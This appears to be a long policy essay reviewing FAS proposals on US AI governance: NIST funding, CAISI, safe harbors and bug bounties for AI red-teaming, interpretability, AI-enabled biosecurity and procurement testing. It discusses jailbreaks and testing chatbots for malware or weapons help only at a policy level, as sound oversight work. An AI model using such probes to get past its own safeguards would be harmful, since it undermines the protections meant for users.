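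The foundation's proposed uses in AI came from a June 2024 paper by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The foundation could pay for fellowships that compete with AI companies for talent, quick evaluations of new systems' risks and benefits, and large prizes for better benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The case is strongest for the evaluations, because a foundation with money in hand could start testing a model within days of its release, while NIST has to work within a budget that Congress set months earlier. Srdanovic noted that philanthropists had already given about $1.5 billion to AI work, but did not estimate how much a NIST foundation would attract.

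Donors may also want something in return. Srdanovic cited two examples from a 2019 Congressional Research Service report. The National Football League funded a study of chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated head injuries, through the National Institutes of Health's foundation, and allegedly tried to influence who would do the research. Coca-Cola gave the CDC Foundation money for research on obesity and diet.

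To prevent such conflicts, the NIST foundation would tell donors that a gift did not entitle them to a particular project or a say in managing one. Donors would have to disclose their interests in projects they wanted to fund, and the foundation could not list them as anonymous in its accounts. Srdanovic also suggested that the foundation set up an advisory board with members from industry, universities, government and advocacy groups, and hold public forums before starting work on subjects such as AI safety.

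These rules are better suited to the football case than to gifts from AI companies. The league allegedly tried to influence one study, whereas an AI developer could pay every year for tests of its own products and stop giving after an unwelcome result. Disclosure would reveal the testers' dependence on that money but would not remove it. A stronger rule would bar developers from funding evaluations, or would pool their money so that no company paid for its own test. Tech Policy Press published a pooling plan for private assessments, in which an independent non-profit would hold the money, choose the assessors and pay them.

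### The EPIC Act

Congress already had a bill to create such a foundation. Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, introduced the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act on 7 June 2024, and the House science committee approved it on 13 June, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act*. Senator Chris Coons, also a Democrat, sponsored a Senate version, S. 4639, and two Republicans joined the bill on 8 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Fischer unveil bipartisan bill to establish NIST nonprofit foundation*. Four former NIST directors backed the bill, but it did not pass before the 118th Congress ended.

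Srdanovic's memo came too late to have prompted the EPIC Act. It cites a paper from June 2024 and came out with the sprint's other memos at the end of that month. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, endorsed the bill on 4 June, so the bill's drafters must have finished most of their work by then. Srdanovic asked Congress to authorise a foundation without mentioning the bill. FAS and dozens of other organisations endorsed the bill, but there is no sign that the memo shaped it.

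Sponsors from both parties reintroduced the *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* on 1 April 2025 as S. 1235 and H.R. 2582. Under the Senate text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the foundation's first eleven voting directors, from a list by the National Academies if the two could agree on one. The board would fill later vacancies itself, and no Commerce Department employee could be a voting member. NIST could give the foundation between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year from its own budget, and the foundation would have to plan to support itself within five years.

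The bill would only partly solve the pay problem. The foundation could give fellowships, stipends, housing and health insurance to guest researchers and other outsiders who work at NIST, but the bill does not provide for salary supplements for NIST's own employees. Federal limits on research funding would apply to any money the foundation transferred to NIST, so the money would be most flexible when the foundation spent it directly.

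The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are more detailed than the memo's but allow donors more influence. Yearly audits would list every donor and any restrictions on the gifts. Directors and staff would have to stay out of decisions that could directly or predictably affect their own finances, those of a relative, or those of a company with which they were negotiating a job. Donors could still earmark gifts, within "appropriate limits" that the board would set. The recusal rule applies only to people inside the foundation, so unless the board forbade it, an AI company with nobody on the board could pay for evaluations of its own models as long as its name appeared in the accounts.

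Neither version had advanced by mid-2026. CongressDocket's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* dates the last action on S. 1235 to 1 April 2025, and AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* lists no action on the House bill after its introduction. The House science committee did not include the EPIC Act among the AI bills it approved in June 2026. Both versions will expire at the end of the current Congress unless it passes one.

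### The government's testers after 2024

While the foundation stalled, the NIST office it might have helped changed its name twice. NIST had launched it as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to help carry out President Biden's executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

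Because Congress has never authorised the center, an administration can easily reshape it. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The next month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

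Srdanovic's safeguards would not have helped here, because they were meant to limit donors' influence. Officials at CAISI work for the president whether or not private money supports their projects. To keep some evaluations public, a foundation would have had to run and publish them itself.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By comparison, NIST had requested $47.7 million for all its AI work in fiscal year 2025, according to ARI's *Policy Recommendations*. Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would establish the center in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year through 2032. The science committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. Companies' participation in the center's tests would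 remain voluntary.

Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in the draft Great American AI Act. He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew what the center would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

FAS later proposed a much larger institution in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which called on the Commerce Department to sponsor a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An FFRDC is a laboratory that an outside organisation runs for an agency under a long-term agreement, as the California Institute of Technology does with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. FFRDCs can pay more than the civil service. According to FAS, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most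 government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more.

A prototype laboratory would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. FAS compared the full version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. FAS thought a NIST foundation could still raise money and run fellowships, but that it "would not provide the sustained, large-scale technical capacity" the department needed. That seems right, since even the CDC Foundation's average income would not cover the full laboratory. The laboratory's drawback is the time needed to set it up, since recent FFRDCs took about 18 months, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear.

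### The legal risk of testing someone else's model

People who want to test a commercial AI model usually need an account, which requires accepting the company's terms of service. Klyman and colleagues reported that leading companies' terms prohibited research on safety and trustworthiness. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot can be made to write malware may therefore lose the account and be unable to finish the study.

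Two federal laws add to the risk for researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, covers unauthorised access to a computer, and a company might argue that a user who broke its terms lacked authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that these controls include the safeguards around its model.

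Klyman and colleagues did not name any AI safety researcher whom a company had sued. They argued that the threat of a lawsuit deters people from starting research, an effect that is hard to measure because abandoned studies leave no record. Responding to the objection that academics already published plenty of such research, they said that much of it came from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assessed, and that thousands of less connected researchers might be unwilling to take the risk. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, a rule protecting good-faith researchers from legal action and account bans. The memo drew on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, an academic paper by Longpre and others that examined the protections AI companies offered.

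Leading developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. A year later, some paid outsiders for reporting security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research. A security flaw might let an attacker steal other users' data, whereas a safety flaw might lead a model to explain how to make a weapon without any break-in.

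### A wider bug bounty and a wider safe harbor

Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to broaden the Pentagon's bug bounty for AI, which the defence law for fiscal year 2024 had limited to security flaws. Their draft clause would give the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer 180 days to expand the programme to "unsafe model behaviors in addition to security vulnerabilities". Where appropriate, contracts would have to allow participation in the programme, making it harder for suppliers to use their terms of service to keep testers out.

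Although the clause says the officer "shall" expand the programme, it then says the officer "may" carry it out and that nothing in the clause requires the department to implement it. It also depends on available funds and does not define unsafe behaviour. A soldier might want a targeting model to give information that would be dangerous in a public chatbot, so the Pentagon would have to define unsafe behaviour separately for each use before it could decide which reports to pay for.

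The other proposal concerned the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill to open social media companies to outside research. Section 9 would create a safe harbor for research on social media platforms, but it probably wouldn't cover research on services such as Microsoft Azure and OpenAI's API. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to include generative AI, but offered no draft text. They also conflated two requests, asking Congress in one passage to make AI companies share data with researchers and in another only to protect researchers from legal liability. Sharing data is a bigger burden on a company than no longer threatening researchers, because it takes staff time and may expose trade secrets.

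A safe harbor could also help people with bad intentions. Someone caught asking a model for a working computer virus could claim to be a researcher, and the company would have only the conversation as evidence. Klyman and colleagues replied that foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway, and that a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules of good-faith research. The second reply is more convincing, but the memo does not set out those rules. Rules about conduct, such as reporting a flaw promptly and not sharing the harmful output, would be easier to enforce than a test of motive.

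Klyman and colleagues had also asked the Copyright Office to exempt AI safety research from section 1201. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the request. But Klyman and colleagues warned that an exemption would still leave researchers exposed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Justice Department had announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under that act, according to CyberScoop. That policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and research on unsafe AI behaviour may not count as security research.

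### What researchers gained

The clearest progress came from industry. In 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a framework that lets companies offer AI researchers protections similar to those for security researchers. It covers AI safety and unintended model behaviour, the gap Klyman and colleagues had identified. But it protects researchers only if a company chooses to adopt it, and Klyman and colleagues had reported that several companies would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. Longpre and Appel (2025) also appealed to developers in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which presented a 34-author paper calling for protections for researchers and a shared system for reporting flaws.

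The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333, would have NIST set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI vulnerabilities and failures. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. Like the "help-line" for AI flaws that Klyman and colleagues had suggested, the bill would give researchers somewhere to send their findings, but the committee's summary mentions no legal protection for those who do. H.R. 9720, the 2024 bill on AI incident reporting, is similar in name and content, so it is a likelier source for the bill than the safe harbor memo.

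A House subcommittee's draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence law includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, with "protected disclosures", according to a law firm's alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). This falls well short of paying outsiders to find unsafe behaviour. The office that Klyman and colleagues wanted to run the bounty is now called the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), so their clause would need redrafting.

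### Auditors and official assessors

Besides requiring incident reports, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest AI developers undergo outside testing. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it enough access to company materials to check whether the company followed its safety framework and whether that framework was adequate. CAISI would license these organizations and receive their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research currently rely on whatever access they can negotiate, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* pointed out in support of the bill.

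The bill would help established auditors but would do little for a graduate student who finds a flaw while using a personal account. It also brings back the problem of donors' influence, because an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. In September 2026, an FAS memo proposed an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse to accredit and fund auditors and mediate their matching with companies. If the clearinghouse made the match, a developer could not simply choose the most lenient auditor.

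Trump's Executive Order 14409 relies instead on classified testing by the government. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security develop secret benchmarks that measure how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models exceed the threshold. The government asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before releasing them to "trusted partners", which receive the models early to help protect critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily.

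In an October 2026 memo, which appears in full alongside *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), FAS objected that the NSA both helps to write the test and decides who passes it. The memo proposed that the Pentagon assign the testing to existing federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. These centers would report whether a model exceeded each threshold, but the NSA's director would still make the decision. FAS estimated that the testing would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. At that volume, the annual cost after the first year works out to between about $700,000 and $3.3 million per evaluation.

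FAS passed over CAISI partly because CAISI could not afford to evaluate enough models within 30 days, a budget shortage that Srdanovic had wanted to ease with private money. The proposed assessors would be independent of AI companies, which do not fund them. They would be less independent of the government, since they work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. FAS acknowledged that they were "not perfectly insulated" but considered them better than an agency that checks its own work.

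FAS also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, at a one-time cost of $2.5 million. Applicants would have to explain what they would do with early access and show that they could keep the model secure and would log its use. An applicant could have a commercial relationship with the developer but could not be chosen because of it. Published criteria would at least let smaller firms find out whether they qualified.

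## What FAS proposed elsewhere on interpretability, biological weapons and federal purchasing

None of the sprint's fifteen memos deals mainly with interpretability, biological weapons or federal purchasing of AI, although the call for ideas asked about federal procurement and dual-use models. FAS took up these subjects in other programmes. It published a set of memos on AI and biology in December 2023, six months before the sprint's memos. Its proposals on federal purchasing appeared in a collection for the administration that took office in January 2025. The memos on interpretability and testing military AI came in 2025 from the AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, a six-month, part-time FAS programme.

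### Looking inside AI models

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Developers make a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve, not by writing its rules by hand, so even they often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* made three recommendations for speeding up this research.

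The memo, by one of the fellows, describes three uses for interpretability. Developers can already correct an outdated fact in a model without retraining it, or remove a secret it has memorised, but the techniques tend to damage the model's other abilities. Knowing how a model stores information might limit that damage. Interpretability might also help to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers can currently find these only by trial and error.

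The first recommendation works through the federal budget. The National Science and Technology Council would name interpretability a strategic priority in the 2025 update of the national plan for AI research. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, would tell agencies to align their budgets with the plan. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and NSF would then request money from Congress for grants, prizes and commitments to buy products that do not exist yet. The memo also lists tax credits among the measures agencies could launch, but only Congress can create them. It gives no total cost.

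Under the second recommendation, agencies would sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Testers would attack a system intended for high-stakes use, and researchers would examine its internal workings to find the cause of each weakness and try to fix it. This work usually requires access to the model's weights, or at least to its internal calculations, which ordinary customers do not get. The memo does not specify how much access companies would have to give. Another fellowship memo, on expanding CAISI, gives a reason they might hesitate. FAS warned that a government centre could not hold weights safely without a computing facility able to resist attacks by foreign states.

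The third recommendation is a purchasing preference for more interpretable systems. Agencies buying AI for high-stakes uses would count their lack of understanding of a system as part of its cost. Suppose one supplier offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency valued the extra risk of the opaque system at $2 million, the second supplier would win. But the agency would have no sound way to arrive at that figure. According to the memo, ranking systems by interpretability is difficult at present, though NIST could develop measures. The preference would therefore have to wait until some of the research succeeds.

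The memo also claims that opacity holds back adoption, citing a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI that leaders would not adopt unpredictable systems and Congress would not fund them. Later evidence mostly suggests otherwise. The value of federal AI contracts rose by more than 1,200% between 2022 and 2023, mainly because of the Pentagon, according to FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. In a 2024 survey that FAS cited in another memo, six in ten public sector professionals named the AI skills gap as their biggest obstacle to using AI tools.

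Distrust sometimes limits how much people use AI systems. In a DARPA programme on autonomous air combat, expert test pilots often overrode the system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. More practice with the system might have solved that problem without research into its internals. The stronger argument for interpretability is that agencies are adopting opaque systems anyway and have few ways to predict how they will fail. But the memo cites industry projections that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years, and recommends other safeguards in the meantime.

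The Trump administration took up part of the idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with CAISI and NSF as partners, and for prioritising these subjects in the next national research plan. This closely resembles the memo's first recommendation, but the memo had come out only weeks earlier. Any influence more likely came through FAS's response to the White House's request for comments in February 2025, which also recommended interpretability research. Other groups were asking for the same thing, and the government's 2019 research plan had already called for more of this work.

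Funding is weaker evidence that FAS's proposals were taken up. FAS warned that the Action Plan would remain "aspirational" without funding, staff and deadlines. CAISI's $10 million for fiscal year 2026 left little for interpretability, and H.R. 8516 would authorise the same amount for fiscal year 2027. The bill's section on CAISI mentions measuring transparency but not interpretability.

A companion memo from 2025, summarised in IAPS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, covers a wider field: unexpected abilities in AI models, the security of AI hardware, and the behaviour of many AI agents working together. It argues that companies will fix failures that annoy customers but underinvest in research with no quick return. DARPA and NSF would lead a consortium in which companies would provide model access, computing credits and engineers, and keep full commercial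 rights to the results. This gives companies a clearer reason to provide access to their models than the interpretability memo does. A fellowship for young researchers and managers of small, fast grants would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants, or $5–10 million as a pilot.

### DNA orders, design tools and sensitive data

Two kinds of AI are relevant to biological weapons. General language models may help untrained people find and understand technical information. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and can propose new proteins or other molecules, may extend what experts can do. FAS's *Bio x AI* collects six memos from a seven-week sprint and focuses on design tools because companies were already developing tests for general models. The press release, *The Biorevolution is Underway* (12 December 2023), gives the number of memos as five.

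A harmful biological design on a computer is dangerous only once someone makes it, so two of the memos proposed checks at that step. Companies that make DNA to order can verify a customer's identity and compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones. Shrestha Rath, a biosecurity researcher, warned that AI-generated designs could make this comparison less reliable. Rath wanted developers of design tools to share information with developers of screening systems, and the government to fund better screening systems and test them against simulated misuse. Designs could also carry a signed digital certificate recording the inputs used to create them. Tessa Alexanian proposed similar checks on customers and experiments at automated laboratories, where people or AI systems can run experiments remotely.

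Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wanted the government to test the design tools themselves. The Energy and Homeland Security departments would run the programme for $2 million a year until 2030, and another $10 million a year would fund a secure test environment at the Energy Department. The main difficulty is that a test can measure what a tool can do but not what its user intends. A tool that helps researchers anticipate how a virus may escape a vaccine could also help someone design such a virus.

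Oliver Crook, a researcher at Oxford, preferred self-governance. Scientists would complete a checklist on a tool's training data, computing power and possible misuse, and a committee at their own institution would review it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) would get $5 million to run the scheme. The committees would know the science, but they would be judging colleagues whose success benefits the institution. Samuel Curtis of The Future Society suggested that the government host design tools on a monitored computing service open to researchers worldwide. That would make misuse easier to notice, but only for tools whose developers chose to use the service. The sixth memo proposed an AI office in the Agriculture Department.

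FAS returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a report on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts that it held with the Future of Life Institute. One participant noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. In one such study, by RAND, language models did not significantly improve test teams' attack plans. By 2026 AI systems were outperforming virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The letter still called the evidence on present-day threats mixed, since answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

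The distinction between general models and design tools is also less clear than it was in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that AI agents may increasingly run several biological tools within one project. Testing each tool alone, as Moulange and Rose proposed, could therefore miss what an agent can do by combining them.

Sensitive data remains the least developed part of FAS's work on biology. According to the 2026 report, large collections of pathogen data help scientists develop vaccines but could also be used to train a harmful model. The report's five policy options cover faster evaluations, research on how much AI helps attackers, DNA screening, controlled access to risky AI capabilities, and better coordination among agencies, but none would restrict such data. A Senate bill, S. 4069, would have NIST develop standards to make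 certain biological datasets ready for AI, which would make the question of access more pressing.

### What the government adopted on biosecurity

DNA screening has advanced furthest. On 29 April 2024, the Biden administration issued OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which required recipients of federal funding for life sciences research to use suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. Funding recipients must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). NIST must write the standards and tests.

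The requirements phase in over 340 days, so they should take full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, citing coverage in *Science*). The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and manufacturers do not have to replace or buy back machines already in laboratories.

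The government has done less about the AI tools. The screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools or the AI models behind them. A July 2026 policy on high-risk research also excludes purely computational work, except in cases such as those involving a country of concern. That policy aims to hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing risks, according to an article by NIH director Jay Bhattacharya quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Crook's committees would have extended this kind of accountability to tool design. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* urges CAISI to evaluate design tools, much as Moulange and Rose had asked other agencies to do.

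President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for a screening framework in October 2023, and Rath wrote partly to help carry it out, so this evidence does not show that FAS was responsible for the screening rules. FAS also supported work in this area, including through joint comments to a congressional commission on biotechnology (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024, *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*). Congress had its own proposal, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) traced a newer screening bill back to that act, which first proposed mandatory standards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could use existing text to extend screening to all buyers.

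### Testing AI before the government buys it

The DNA policy uses the government's purchasing power by requiring suppliers that want customers with federal grants to screen their orders. FAS has proposed using federal AI spending in a similar way. In FAS's *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond*, Dan Bateyko suggested that agencies build trustworthy AI practices into grant competitions and enforce them against reckless recipients. Kawakami, Zhu and Holstein wanted a federal centre to help state and local governments buy AI. Clara Langevin proposed that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, build an online platform to guide officials through each stage of buying an AI system.

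FAS said that a GSA-led "procurement toolbox" in the July 2025 Action Plan closely mirrored Langevin's recommendation. The resemblance is partial, because the toolbox was meant to help agencies choose among AI models, whereas Langevin's platform would explain the purchasing rules. OMB's memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025 is a closer match, because in it OMB told GSA to produce purchasing guides and an online repository of resources for agencies. Neither resemblance proves that Langevin influenced the policy, since a shared guide is an obvious remedy for complicated rules.

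The benchmarking memo went further by proposing to require suppliers to take part in benchmarking before the Pentagon awarded a contract. The Pentagon already had a benchmarking pilot with the company Scale AI, but the memo described such testing as too piecemeal and too dependent on vendors. Under the proposal, a Pentagon team would attack the models using classified knowledge of threats, and a central repository would keep the results. Testing would continue after deployment because a model's performance can decline as conditions change.

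The tests would reflect the intended use. For a system that identifies objects in satellite images, they might measure accuracy, speed under pressure and resistance to manipulated data. The Pentagon would also test people and AI together, since a good model can perform badly if its operators trust it too much or too little. Another 2025 memo applied this idea to nuclear command systems and recommended tests with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure.

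The benchmarking memo proposes an extra $10 million, which would double the existing budget for testing and research. According to the memo, benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions. At $2 million each, the increase would cover five models and leave nothing for new staff or simulations. The memo gives GPT-3, which dates from 2020, as its example of an advanced model, probably by mistake for a newer one.

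OMB's main guidance on using AI, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, overlaps with this plan by requiring agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. But the guidance excludes national security systems, where the benchmarking memo would matter most. The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 do not address this omission, because they measure whether a model can hack, not whether it suits a military task.

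Title III of U.S. House bill H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), covers the people and offices that would manage federal AI, with sections on federal AI standards, agency AI officers, a council of chief AI officers and reports by the Government Accountability Office. OMB's guidance already provides for such officers and a council, but a later administration could rewrite it, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute. The bill would protect them only temporarily, because the part on the officers and council includes an expiry clause. The benchmarking memo proposed that the council help run its repository, but no heading in Title III mentions benchmarks or testing before purchase.

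Purchasing rules can raise safety standards without a new regulator. A company that improves a model to win a federal contract may sell the improved version to everyone else. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped the DNA policy would have a similar effect, with suppliers extending screening to all their customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) recommended federal procurement requirements partly because access to the American market could spread screening abroad. Computing has a precedent in the FedRAMP programme, under which outside assessors test the security of commercial cloud services before federal officials decide whether to accept the risk.

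The drawback is that each test before a contract takes time, and the supplier may have released a newer model by the end. Large companies can cope with the testing more easily than start-ups, so strict rules may reduce the choice of suppliers. The rules also don't affect developers that do not want federal business.

The government can also use its purchasing to influence what suppliers build. The Action Plan directed agencies to buy only from developers whose models were "free from top-down ideological bias". FAS objected that this standard had no agreed definition and that agencies could easily misuse it. The same objection applies to FAS's proposed preference for interpretable AI, since an agency could favour a supplier by calling its model easier to understand. Published tests with fixed pass marks would make this favouritism harder, but the Pentagon could not publish tests that rely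 on classified threats.
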